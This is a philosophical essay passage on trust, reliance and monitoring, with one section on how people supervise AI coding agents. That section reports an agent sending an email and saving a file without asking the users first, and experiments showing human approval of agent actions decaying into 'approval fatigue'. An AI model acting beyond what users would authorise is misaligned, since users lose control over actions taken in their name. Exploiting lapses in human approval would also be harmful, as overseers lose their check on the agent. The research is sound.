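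The general definition also defines trust as the property of being advantageous to the trustor. Taken literally, this means that Ana never trusted Ben if he was stealing from the firm all along. The narrower definition for programs avoids this result because it requires only that the trustor save effort, and Ana saved effort even while Ben was stealing.

Taddeo later wrote in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* that "delegation without supervision characterises the presence of trust." She applies this to conversation too. If Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed, he doesn't walk down the road to check, because he trusts her. Taddeo also warns against "trust and forget". Her example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend over two years,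 COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. So Taddeo doesn't think that less supervision is always better, and she calls for rules that require meaningful human oversight.

### Measuring trust by monitoring

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, who proposed the layered model, make monitoring central to trust in *How much do you trust me?* (2023). On their account, which they call "trust as anti-monitoring", the more a trustor monitors, the less she trusts, other things equal. They quote a late remark of Baier's that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Their account has no threshold, and the trustor need not believe that the trustee is trustworthy.

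Monitoring here means supervision, not the broader "control" of the layered model. The account measures it as the cost m that the trustor plans, at the outset, to spend on it. The other ingredient is the stakes, the gain that the trustor expects less the loss she expects:

S = pG − (1 − p)L

G is what she gains if the trustee succeeds, L is what she loses if the trustee fails, and p is her estimate of the probability of success. Because she expects checking to help, p depends on m, the level of monitoring. Loi and colleagues call this relationship between m and p the perceived reliability function.

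They then define trust as a property of reliance with positive stakes that obeys two axioms: trust falls as monitoring increases if the schedule stays the same, and it rises with the stakes if monitoring stays the same. The second axiom makes sense because it holds G and L fixed, so the stakes can rise only if the trustor comes to think the trustee is more reliable.

Many formulas could satisfy such axioms. Loi and colleagues choose a family of them by assuming that a little extra monitoring reduces trust in proportion to the trust already there, and reduces it more when the stakes are low. One of the simplest members is

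t(m) = 1 / (1 + I(m)), where I(m) = ∫₀ᵐ dz / S(z).

The integral adds up 1/S over every level of monitoring from zero to the planned one. Full trust is 1, and trust approaches 0 as monitoring grows without limit.

Their example is Claire, a chief executive whose staff are to carry out a project. Success would bring the company $150,000 and failure would cost it $100,000. Claire thinks the chance of success would be 0.60 without monitoring, and that enough monitoring would make success certain. The example assumes that her confidence rises linearly between those points, so $65,000 of monitoring brings it to 0.86. The stakes are then $115,000, and I(m) is the natural logarithm of 115,000/50,000, or about 0.83. Claire's trust is therefore 1/1.83, or 0.55.

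If Claire planned only $20,000 of monitoring, her trust would be 0.75 by the same formula, although her confidence in the project would drop to 0.68. Loi and colleagues intend this result, because someone who needs to watch her staff closely before she feels sure of them doesn't trust them very much, however sure she ends up.

The formula goes wrong when monitoring reaches zero. The integral is then zero too, so trust equals 1 whatever the trustor expects, provided the stakes are positive. With Claire's gains and losses, they are positive whenever her confidence is above 0.40. If she never monitored her staff, she would trust them as fully at a confidence of 0.41 as she would if she were certain of them. This conflicts with the second axiom, under which she should trust them more when she is more confident.

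The general formula also has a practical problem. It contains a parameter for how quickly trust falls as monitoring rises. The proposed way to estimate this parameter is to ask Claire how much she would trust her team at very low levels of monitoring, so the measure depends partly on the kind of self-report it might have replaced.

### Unchecked doubts and unnecessary checks

Several ordinary cases count against identifying trust with a lack of supervision. In each of the following, Ana doubts Ben but leaves him alone:

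- The bank charges so much for daily statements that a check would cost more than it is likely to save.
- The bank shows payments only a month later, when she can no longer reverse them.
- She means to look at his list every Friday, but she keeps forgetting.

In a fourth case she has complete confidence in Ben, but the firm's auditor insists that she countersign every payment, so she reads each line.

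Loi and colleagues can answer the case of the forgetful Ana because they count the monitoring she planned, not the monitoring she carried out. She planned to check every Friday, so she doesn't have full trust. They answer the first two cases by treating the cost of monitoring as part of the context and holding that comparisons of trust are meaningful only within the same context. This is reasonable, but it rules out many comparisons people want to make. For example, Ana may want to know whether she trusts Ben more than the software, and the cost of checking each may be very different.

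The auditor's demand is harder to deal with. Ana plans the checks and spends her time on them, so the formula lowers her trust in Ben even though she does not doubt him.

A better repair is to ask how much Ana is disposed to monitor. Loi and colleagues state their basic intuition in these terms, though their formula counts planned spending. The doubting Ana would read the statements if they were free, and the confident Ana would stop countersigning at once if the auditor no longer required it. Both dispositions match what we would say about her trust.

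But a person can also lack the disposition to check because of something unrelated to trust. Taddeo's bank customer doesn't read his statements because he is careless. Loi and colleagues describe a worker who ignores or forgets every correction, so supervising him wastes money. His employer gives him simple tasks and leaves him alone because he is untrustworthy. If he became more conscientious, she would have a reason to supervise him more. Someone who trusts may also still check. A good mentor may read a trainee's work every day, without doubting it, because she wants to be able to praise it.

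To exclude these cases, we have to add that the trustor refrains from checking because of what she thinks of the trustee. Loi and colleagues similarly hold that qualities that make someone trustworthy, such as conscientiousness, make it fitting not to monitor them, by "silencing rather than outweighing reasons for monitoring". They take this from the philosopher Arnon Keren, who thinks a trustor responds to special reasons against monitoring and so may ignore some evidence. Loi and colleagues leave the condition out of their definition of trust because they want to allow high trust in someone the trustor doesn't consider highly trustworthy.

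Yet the cases seem to require the condition, and once we add it, trust is no longer just a way of delegating. Ana's hands-off delegation is a case of trust because she is confident in Ben. People normally show such confidence by leaving the other person unsupervised, which is also much of what makes trust useful. Taddeo's conclusion fits this reading better than her definition does, since the conclusion describes delegating and not supervising as effects of trust on the trustor's behaviour.

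An example in Kearns (2022), *Contextual Trust*, shows why the identification is tempting all the same. Kearns lends his car to a friend who learned to drive in the suburbs. The friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, so he may now drive alone near home, but Kearns goes along when he drives in the city. Here supervision follows trust exactly. It does so because Kearns can choose when to go along, and his only reason for going is his doubt about the friend's driving. (Kearns himself puts the trust in an unquestioning attitude, an idea he adapts from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen.)

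### How people supervise AI agents

Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, have produced a lot of data on how people check their work, and many ask permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Most requests are probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too, so the high approval rate doesn't show that developers trust the agent almost completely. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they are still checking its work.

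In a more informative experiment from the same article, researchers replaced one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these results to argue for replacing human approval with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people may be more careful in real work. Some of the decline within a session could be growing trust, since fifty harmless requests are weak evidence that the next one is harmless. Much of it is probably what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

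Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people scrutinize an agent depends on trust, but also on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time people have. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

A survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, suggests that the link between trust and checking is weaker still. It covered both the code that agents write and the actions they take along the way, such as running commands or reading files. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices,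 did this more often than those who did not. If approving actions without close review were a sign of confidence, one would expect them to do it less often. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests, though a survey of volunteers can't settle that.

Experience also changes how people supervise. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In its own analysis, which The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual shift toward automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that the product requires manual approval by default, so some users may just be adjusting it to their taste. The interruptions suggest a further explanation, that experienced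 users have replaced one kind of supervision with another. This would fit a small survey in *Hedwig* (2026), in which 11 of 21 experienced users said they preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

These studies mostly concern people who check too little for their level of trust. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found people who wanted a check even though they thought the agent had done well. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech each used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales, including these three:

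| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All twenty students objected that the agent sent the email without asking, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One of them had told the agent to send the email and still expected it to stop for a review first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent went beyond what the user would have authorised, not that it made a mistake. The reaction also appeared when the agent saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students. The check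 on the final assignment had the highest stakes but caused no such reaction, presumably because the student could look at the file before submitting it.

The study is small and has other weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways. It also received the lowest rating for success, so some of the drop in trust may reflect a worse result rather than the missing preview. The students reported what they wanted, but the study did not measure how much they would have checked.

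Even so, their wish to see the email first is more like the auditor's demand than like doubt about Ben. People may want to approve an email to a professor no matter who drafts it. So a user may insist on approving every message despite having a good deal of confidence in the agent, or approve everything despite having very little.

Less checking indicates more trust only when the trustor could easily have checked, had no other reason to do so, and held back because of what she thought of the trustee. If Ana stops reading the software's payment list in March, she may be impressed by two months without an error, or she may be tired of reading sixty lines at the end of a long day. An observer who knows only that she stopped can't tell which, and neither explanation settles whether she was right to stop.

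## Evidence and expected gain as grounds of trust

Whether Ana was right to stop reading the software's payment list depends on how likely the payments were to be correct and how much a mistake would have cost the firm. On one influential view, only these two factors matter, and trust is justified when the trustee will probably do the task and the possible gain is worth the risk of loss.

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as "a particular level of subjective probability" that someone will perform a given action. He thought that calling people trustworthy implies they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, finds that most research on trust in management relies on definitions of this kind. Gambetta's definition does not specify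 how high the probability must be.

### Coleman's rule

One Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London. A shipyard in Amsterdam had repaired one of his ships and would not release it without £200,000 in cash. A weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, and with nothing signed, the manager at Hambros had a bank in Amsterdam promise the yard its money.

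The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treats the manager's decision as a bet. If the shipowner repays, Hambros is better off than if it had refused him, by a gain G that consists mostly of future business. If he doesn't, Hambros is worse off by a loss L of £200,000. Let p be the probability that he repays. The bet has a positive expected value when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when

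p/(1 − p) > L/G.

If Hambros valued the future business at £10,000, the ratio of potential loss to potential gain (L/G) would be 20, and the manager would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of repayment. Coleman assumes that the trustor is indifferent to risk. A small bank that could not survive the loss might reasonably demand better odds.

Suppose Ana's time is worth more to the firm than Ben's, so the firm gains 40 euros if she gives him a month's invoices and he pays them all correctly. If a payment goes astray, the firm loses 600 euros. L/G is then 15, so p must exceed 15/16, or 0.9375. Over four years, Ben has closed the monthly books 48 times without error. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which here gives 49/50, or 0.98. If closing the books is a fair guide to paying invoices, Ana should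 give Ben the job, and the firm can expect to gain 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 600 = 27.20 euros a month.

Software with a 0.99 chance of paying each invoice correctly would not qualify, because its chance of paying all sixty correctly is only about 0.55. It would need a chance of about 0.9989 on each invoice, which allows roughly one mistake in 930 invoices.

Coleman's rule combines evidence about the trustee with facts about the stakes, and only the evidence about the trustee bears on p. His examples of intermediaries show the difference. A farmer who had just bought his land broke his hay baler with rain on the way. A neighbour asked another farmer for help, and that farmer, who had never met the newcomer, baled the field for the price of the fuel. The neighbour acted as an adviser, and his good opinion of the newcomer gave the second farmer a reason to expect help in return one day. Hambros, by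 contrast, acted as a guarantor, and a guarantee reduces L without making the trustee more honest. Hambros owed the Amsterdam bank £200,000 whatever the shipowner did, so that bank could pay the yard without much confidence in him.

Insurance works the same way. If a policy refunded 500 of the 600 euros, the p that Ana needs would fall from 0.9375 to about 0.71. She could then reasonably give the invoices to a much sloppier clerk. In Hieronymi's terms, only the evidence for p can justify Ana's trust, while G and L help determine whether her confidence is strong enough to act on.

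The estimate of p must rest on good evidence. Coleman notes that p is often the least well known of the three quantities, which is why merchant bankers work so hard to collect information. He thinks a trustor looks for information that will move her estimate well away from the point where she would be indifferent. Dominic Furlong, writing about trust in economics, points out that the calculative theory assumes people can attach a probability to any future event. He thinks we need another conception of trust if some calculations are too hard for people even when they have the information.

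### What a check is worth

Coleman's rule gives Ana a choice between handing over the invoices and keeping them. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that such models leave out the alternatives to trust, including insurance and monitoring. Suppose Ana can read through Ben's list before the money leaves the bank. The check costs c in time and catches a share d of failures, and a failure that she catches costs nothing more. On average the check saves (1 − p)dL, so it pays when

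(1 − p)dL > c.

Let p be 0.98, d be 0.8 and c be 15 euros. The check then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 = 9.60 euros a month, which is less than the 15 euros it costs. Ana should skip the check and accept that Ben will cost the firm 600 euros about once in fifty months.

Now suppose the firm starts buying machinery, and a payment that goes astray would cost 6,000 euros. The table gives the expected monthly gain in euros, compared with Ana doing the work herself.

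| Loss from a failure | Delegate without checking | Delegate and check |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 27.20 | 21.80 |
| 6,000 | −80.80 | 0.20 |

At the higher loss, delegation is barely worthwhile with the check and not worthwhile without it. If p were 0.979 instead of 0.98, the firm would expect to lose about a euro a month. Nobody can estimate a colleague's reliability to the nearest thousandth, so Ana should treat this case as undecided and look for more information, a better check or a way to limit the loss.

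Ana is equally confident in Ben in both rows of the table, but she should check his work only in the second. This is another reason not to equate trust with a lack of supervision. A check can also make up for a lack of confidence. At a loss of 600 euros, Ana could give the invoices to a clerk with a p of 0.85 if she read his list, whereas without a check he would need a p of 0.9375. She should skip the check only for someone whose p is above about 0.97.

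The calculation so far leaves out how the check affects Ben. In James's model, an employer who catches a worker shirking dismisses him without pay. A worker who knows he is being monitored therefore has more to lose by shirking and is more likely to do what he agreed to. If Ben's p rose to 0.99 because he knew that Ana read the list, checking at the higher loss would be worth 12.60 euros a month instead of 0.20. At the lower loss, it still wouldn't be worth her time. Deterrence also works only on some failures. Fear of discovery may stop Ben from stealing, but it probably won't stop him from misreading order forms.

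### Self-interest as a reason to expect performance

James also criticises Coleman for taking p as given, without explaining what makes a trustee likely to perform. Russell Hardin, a political scientist, explained this by self-interest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, a trustworthy person wants to keep his relationship with the trustor and so makes her interests part of his own. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". For example, Ben hopes that Ana will recommend him for promotion, and Ana wants the suppliers paid, so Ben has his own reason to make sure they are paid.

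This reason weakens as the end of the relationship approaches. James describes a game by the economist David Kreps in which one player chooses whether to trust another, who then honours or abuses that trust. If they play only once, the second player does better by abusing the trust, so the first player foresees this and refuses to trust. But the second player has a reputation to protect if they are likely enough to play again.

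Ben's incentive to be honest depends heavily on how likely he is to keep dealing with Ana. To take some invented figures, suppose he could steal 600 euros but would permanently lose her good opinion, which is worth 50 euros a month to him and has a 0.95 chance of lasting from each month to the next. His expected loss would be 50 × 0.95/0.05 = 950 euros, so theft doesn't pay. If the firm begins to lay people off and the chance falls to 0.90, his expected loss is only 450 euros, which is less than he would gain by stealing.

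Hardin thinks a trustor should roughly estimate whether the trustee will be trustworthy and correct the estimate as evidence comes in. The philosopher Thomas Simpson also defends following the evidence. News of the layoffs is evidence of this kind, even though it concerns the firm's finances and Ben has done nothing wrong. It need not change Ana's mind, because people differ in how far incentives move them. James describes the temptation to exploit trust as a gap between a person's incentives and his character. If Ben is honest enough, he would pay the suppliers even on his last day at the firm.

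The Encyclopedia's main objection to Hardin is the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them near him so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He looks after most of their interests because he has an interest in maintaining the relationship, so he is trustworthy on Hardin's account. But the women would deny that he is trustworthy if they knew why he employed them.

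Hardin's defenders could reply that the employer's motive is poor evidence about how he will behave. He may lose interest in a woman as she grows older, or punish one who becomes engaged, so the women would be wrong to rely on him for long. This is a good reason to ask about motives even if performance is all that matters. But suppose he pays and promotes every one of them fairly until she retires. The women could count on fair treatment but would still be right to say that he didn't deserve their trust. Encapsulated interest can therefore be a good reason to expect performance without making anyone trustworthy in the sense the women care about.

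### Trusting with skill and trusting by luck

A trustor can reason well from her evidence and still owe her success to luck. In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter compares trusting to shooting at a target, adapting the comparison from Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge. On Carter's account, competent trusting has to be reliable only under suitable conditions. Conditions are suitable when the trustor is mentally fit, nobody has manipulated her into trusting, and the risk, effort and skill involved in the trustee's task are within normal bounds.

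The reliability required depends on the activity. Carter notes that a competent baseball hitter may need to succeed only about 30 per cent of the time. Ana stands to lose 600 euros or gain 40, so Coleman's rule suggests that her judgments of people like Ben must be right more than fifteen times out of sixteen for her to gain on average.

In Carter's main example of luck, Inspector Pazzi asks a museum curator, Dr Fell, to help him catch an art thief. Pazzi knows that Fell has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover, and Fell tosses a coin to decide whether to betray the inspector. The toss goes Pazzi's way. He trusted competently, but his trust succeeded because of the coin. Carter calls this "Gettier trust", after a well-known problem about justified beliefs that are true only by luck.

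The distinction between justified and well-grounded trust already covers much of this case. Pazzi's trust was justified but hardly well-grounded, since a man who lets a coin decide whether to betray you is not trustworthy in that matter. Carter's account adds more when trust is both justified and well-grounded. Suppose a glowing reference persuades Ana to trust a new clerk to pay her suppliers. His former employer confused him with another man of the same name, but the clerk happens to be just as good. Ana's trust is justified because she had good evidence, and well-grounded because the clerk is trustworthy. He pays the suppliers, but on Carter's account Ana's trust isn't apt, because it succeeded through luck rather than her competence, and she can't expect the same luck with the next clerk.

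Apt trust can still be fragile. Carter imagines a Mr X who overestimates his influence over people. He gives Mrs Y some confidential information, and she keeps it to herself. His trust was apt because the risk was ordinary and he is a good enough judge in ordinary cases. But he doesn't know the limits of his judgment, and he would just as readily have given her information worth a fortune to her, when his judgment would not have been reliable.

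Carter therefore adds a second level. Trust is "convictive" if it is apt and the trustor's own sound assessment of the risk guides her to trust aptly. In another example, Sherlock Holmes judges correctly that he can safely trust Mrs Hudson with a task, but he is bored and decides by tossing a coin. His trust is apt and his assessment is sound, but the assessment doesn't guide him, so his trust isn't convictive. Ana's trust would be convictive if she gave Ben the ordinary invoices because she knew she could judge his reliability with these, and would have reconsidered before giving him the payments for machinery.

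Carter uses this second level to bypass the puzzle that checking on people seems to destroy trust in them, but doesn't claim to solve it. A parent who spends the evening watching the babysitter through a hidden camera is gathering good evidence but not trusting her. At the second level, the parent would mainly examine her own judgment, which she can do without spying on anyone. But examining one's own judgment can't always be separated from assessing the other person. If Ana discovers that she consistently overrates people with calm voices, she also has to lower her estimate of Ben.

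### Betting on people and trusting them

The philosopher Karen Jones calls accounts like Gambetta's "risk-assessment views". On these views, we trust people whenever we think there is little risk in relying on them, whatever their motives. According to the Encyclopedia, Jones and others object that such views don't try to distinguish trust from reliance. Coleman's rule, for example, applies equally well to the firm's delivery van, even though the van doesn't betray Ana if it fails to start. If using the van saves 40 euros when it starts and costs 600 when it doesn't, she should count on it only if its chance of starting is above 0.9375.

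Carter thinks his account helps distinguish trust from reliance. On his account, reliance succeeds if the thing relied on behaves as expected, whereas trust, at least the trust that mature people aspire to, also aims at choosing well whom to trust. But people can also be skilled at choosing what to rely on. A mechanic may know which van will start on a frosty morning, yet he doesn't trust it in the sense that would allow it to betray him. Skill in choosing therefore doesn't distinguish trust from reliance.

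Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, argued against using the word "trust" for calculated risks. According to Cohen, Williamson thought that Hambros lent the money because it knew more about the shipowner than other banks did and had the best prospect of future business from him. In Williamson's view, this explains the loan completely, so adding that the manager trusted the shipowner is redundant, and it is misleading if it suggests that something besides calculation was at work. He concluded that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms" and reserved the word for personal relationships in which people do not monitor each other, are ready to forgive, and value the relationship as a whole. Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, holds instead that trust is inescapably calculative.

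Cohen accepts Williamson's argument against defining trust as a calculation, but he denies that calculation excludes trust. He separates what trust is from why someone trusts in a particular case. He defines trust as relying on another's commitment. If a firm gives up the protection of a contract only because its partner stands to profit from the deal, it is betting. It trusts if it relies on the partner's commitment, even if it chose to do so after weighing the costs. An observer may be unable to tell which the firm is doing.

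Defenders of the betting view can concede Williamson's point about the word "trust" and still keep their rule. To decide who will pay the invoices, Ana needs to know how likely each candidate is to pay them properly, what a failure would cost, and whether a check is worth her time. She can treat motives as evidence about future performance. If the software is more likely than Ben to pay the invoices properly and everything else is equal, the rule favours the software, whether or not anyone can trust it. She would still need to estimate that probability for an AI agent, which may be hard.

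This reply is largely right about the decision to delegate. Someone who ignored the odds because she admired the trustee's character would be careless with the firm's money. But the calculation yields only a predictive expectation, which is a belief about what Ben or the van will do. If the van fails to start, Ana should lower her estimate of its reliability and perhaps replace it. If Ben steals from the firm, she should lower her estimate of him too, but she will also think that he owed it to her not to steal. No choice of p, G and L accounts for that obligation.

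## Obligation, goodwill and commitment as grounds of trust

When Ana gives Ben the invoices, she expects that he will pay them. She also expects it of him, and will hold it against him if he doesn't. *Introduction* (Dormandy, 2020), an overview of theories of trust, shows that either expectation can occur without the other. A woman who has worked late may expect that her partner will do the dishes, because he usually does on such evenings, but she doesn't expect it of him if it is her turn. On an evening when it is his turn, she expects it of him, but he often forgets, so she doesn't expect that he will do it.

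Coleman's rule requires only a predictive expectation, the belief that someone will do something. Expecting it of them is a normative expectation. The person who holds it thinks the other ought to act, and that a failure to do so would wrong her as well as prove her prediction mistaken.

### Disappointment and betrayal

Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours set their clocks by it. Baier remarks that if Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. They had excellent evidence about when he would appear, probably better than most people have about their friends. But he didn't owe them a walk, so they would have had no grounds to reproach him.

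Richard Holton distinguishes trust from reliance by how the trustor regards the trustee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a trustor is ready to feel betrayed if the trustee fails, and takes a "participant stance" toward her, which means treating her as a person responsible for her actions. Kant's neighbours relied on him as a clock but were not ready to feel betrayed by him.

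Holton describes the trustor's feelings well, but he doesn't explain when they are appropriate. Karen Jones objects that people sometimes fail by accident. If Ben breaks his leg on the way to the office on the last day of the month, Ana would be wrong to feel betrayed, however ready she was to feel it. Katherine Hawley objects that people take the participant stance in many dealings that have nothing to do with trust. Her partner might rely on her to cook dinner every night, and treat her as a responsible person, while knowing that she would hate him to make it a matter of trust. If she stays out one evening and he goes hungry, she hasn't betrayed him.

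O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, compares trust to friendship. Friends are disposed to feel betrayed by each other, but they can also really betray each other, because they owe each other loyalty. Describing how friends feel could not explain why they owe it. Similarly, someone who says "But I trusted you" is complaining that the other person wronged her, and we can ask what makes the complaint fair.

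Four cases help to test the several accounts of trust that philosophers have proposed. A good account should explain why Kant's neighbours don't trust him, and why a confidence trickster doesn't trust the victim whose kindness he exploits. It should allow that a visitor can trust a stranger to give him directions. It should also explain why people sometimes don't want others to trust them.

### Goodwill

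Baier grounds trust in goodwill. As a first approximation, she says that to trust someone is to accept that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, without expecting them to. In her example, shoppers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep him from selling them poisoned food, without trusting him. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't conflict with his profits.

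Goodwill explains much of why betrayal hurts. When a friend reveals your secret because she couldn't be bothered to keep it, you learn how little she cares for you, and this may hurt more than the gossip. Goodwill also explains the case of Kant's neighbours, who relied on his habits and didn't need him to care about them.

The stranger is harder to classify. Baier thinks we trust strangers to give us correct directions, or to tell us if they don't know the way, and she allows that the goodwill involved may be minimal. Critics reply that we often trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. The disagreement depends largely on what "goodwill" means. If it means friendly feeling, the visitor has no reason to think the stranger has any toward him. In her early work, Jones used a broader sense that included conscientiousness and general benevolence. She later worried that this made goodwill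 "a meaningless catchall", since it meant only that the trustee had some positive motive.

Holton's trickster raises a different problem. A man at a station tells a woman that he has lost his wallet and needs the fare home. His plan depends entirely on her goodwill. He knows that she might lack it and walk away, but he doesn't expect her to. He comes very close to satisfying Baier's definition, yet he doesn't trust her, and he has no grounds for complaint if she walks away. Zac Cogley proposes that a trustor must also believe that the trustee owes him goodwill. This excludes the trickster, but only by adding a belief about what one person owes another to the reliance on goodwill.

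Goodwill also doesn't determine what the trustee should do. Baier imagines walking into lonely library stacks after judging that the few people there are harmless. A woman among them seizes her from behind, frightening but not hurting her, and says with apparent sincerity that she did it for Baier's own good, to teach her a lesson. The woman may mean well, but Baier didn't trust her to do this.

Goodwill alone also can't explain why some trust is unwelcome. If an acquaintance assumes that you will spend Saturday helping him move house, you probably mind his counting on you rather than his thinking you are kind. Jones's early account therefore added that the trustor expects the trustee to be moved to act by the thought that he is counting on her. This identifies the burden of being counted on, but it doesn't exclude the trickster, who also hopes that his victim will help because he seems to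 be counting on her.

### Counting on someone

Jones later gave up the goodwill requirement but kept the idea that trustworthy people respond to being counted on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her later view, when someone counts on a trustworthy person to do something, she sees that as a compelling reason to do it. Her underlying motive may be love, duty or conscientiousness. Ill will and indifference are incompatible with trustworthiness because a person with either attitude is unlikely to see another's dependence as a reason to help. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit defend a similar view, on which the trustor must make his reliance clear to the trustee.

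The visitor who asks for directions supports this view well. Until he spoke, the stranger had no reason to think about the way to the cathedral. Now she can see that he will go wherever she points, which gives her a reason to point the right way. He doesn't need to guess whether she is kind, polite or proud of her city. The view can also exclude the trickster if the trustor's expectation is normative, because the trickster expects that his victim will respond to his story but doesn't expect it of her.

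But people also seem to trust others who don't know they are being trusted. Baier mentions passengers who fall asleep on a train, trusting the strangers beside them not to take advantage. A stranger who hasn't noticed the sleeper can't recognise his trust as a reason not to take advantage. O'Neil thinks that nobody can betray trust without knowing of it. O'Neil could say that a passenger who steals the sleeper's wallet wrongs him whether or not she knew that he trusted her.

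A more serious question is how much a trustee owes someone who relies on her without her invitation. O'Neil describes Andy, a doctoral student who registers for a conference and relies on Sara to feed his laboratory mice while he is away. If the mice die, he will lose at least two years of work. Sara learns of this, but she has never encouraged him to rely on her, and looking after the mice isn't her job.

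O'Neil agrees with Jones that Sara can't simply ignore the situation, even if Andy has been presumptuous. But any obligation she has comes from a general duty to help. Jonathan, who also knows about the mice and could easily feed them, may have the same obligation, although Andy isn't relying on him. Sara could also meet her obligation by asking someone else to feed the mice, or by warning Andy in time. If she owed it to him to do what he trusted her to do, neither would be enough. It also makes no difference if Andy hopes she will do it out of affection, because she doesn't owe him affection either.

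This explains what is wrong with unwelcome trust. If Kant's neighbours had written to tell him that they set their clocks by his walks, he might have had some reason to warn them before changing his routine, but their letter could not have obliged him to keep walking.

### Obligations and commitments

Nickel (2007), in *Trust and Obligation-Ascription*, holds that if Ana trusts Ben to pay the invoices, she ascribes to him an obligation to pay them, meaning she thinks he must do it and that it would be appropriate to blame him if he didn't. The clearest cases are those where the trustee has accepted a job, as Ben has. The trickster doesn't think his victim is obliged to give him money, and Kant's neighbours didn't think he was obliged to go for a walk. A visitor may think a stranger is free to walk past him but mustn't deliberately misdirect him. Nickel argues that ascribing an obligation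 can motivate people even without a definite agreement, which fits this case.

The account also allows for unwelcome trust, because a trustor can ascribe an obligation that doesn't exist. If Andy mistakenly thinks that Sara has to feed his mice, he trusts her in Nickel's sense. Nickel insists that we can describe someone as trusting another person without agreeing that the other person has an obligation.

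Nickel also distinguishes the attitude of trust from its ground. Ana's attitude includes the thought that Ben has an obligation, but her ground for trusting him may be purely predictive, such as his four years of clean audits. So in Nickel's thesis, attributing an obligation to someone is part of trusting them, but the obligation need not be the reason for trusting them.

O'Neil concludes from cases like Sara's that trust can add to an existing obligation but can't create one. When Ana expects Ben to be trustworthy, she honours him by treating him as someone who does what he ought. In O'Neil's view, this gives Ben a further obligation to her to live up to it. If he steals the suppliers' money, he violates the firm's property rights, as anyone else in the office would by stealing it, and he also betrays Ana's trust, which only he can do.

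Hawley argues that a normative expectation is appropriate because the trustee has a commitment. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and you eat what is left. You rely on him, but if he brings less one day he has done nothing wrong. Now suppose the two of you enjoy eating together, he tells you what he plans to bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If this amounts to a commitment and he turns up without any food, you can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

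Hawley understands commitments broadly. They can be explicit or implicit, trivial or weighty, and a person's role can give him a commitment he doesn't want. The commitment need not be to the trustor. If your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, you can trust the friend to keep that promise. Still, Kant had no commitment to walk, and Sara has none to feed the mice. A stranger who stops to give directions arguably takes on an implicit commitment to say what she believes is true, though she had none before she stopped.

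The trickster usually poses no problem for this account, because he relies on his victim's kindness and not on any commitment. But suppose he persuades her to promise to give him 500 euros tomorrow. Hawley could say that a promise obtained by fraud is not a commitment, and that the trickster knows this. It seems more natural to say that he trusts her to keep her promise, although he has no right to complain if she breaks it.

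Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to Hawley's account. A sailor's ship has sunk, and he is struggling in the water with other enlisted men while the officers are relatively safe in lifeboats. The navy rescuers have a duty to save the officers first. The sailor trusts them to ignore that duty, but they follow it and he nearly drowns. He feels betrayed, although they did what they were committed to do. Hawley might answer that the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to help whoever was in most danger. But if commitments include whatever the sailor thinks the rescuers ought to do, her account becomes hard to distinguish from Nickel's.

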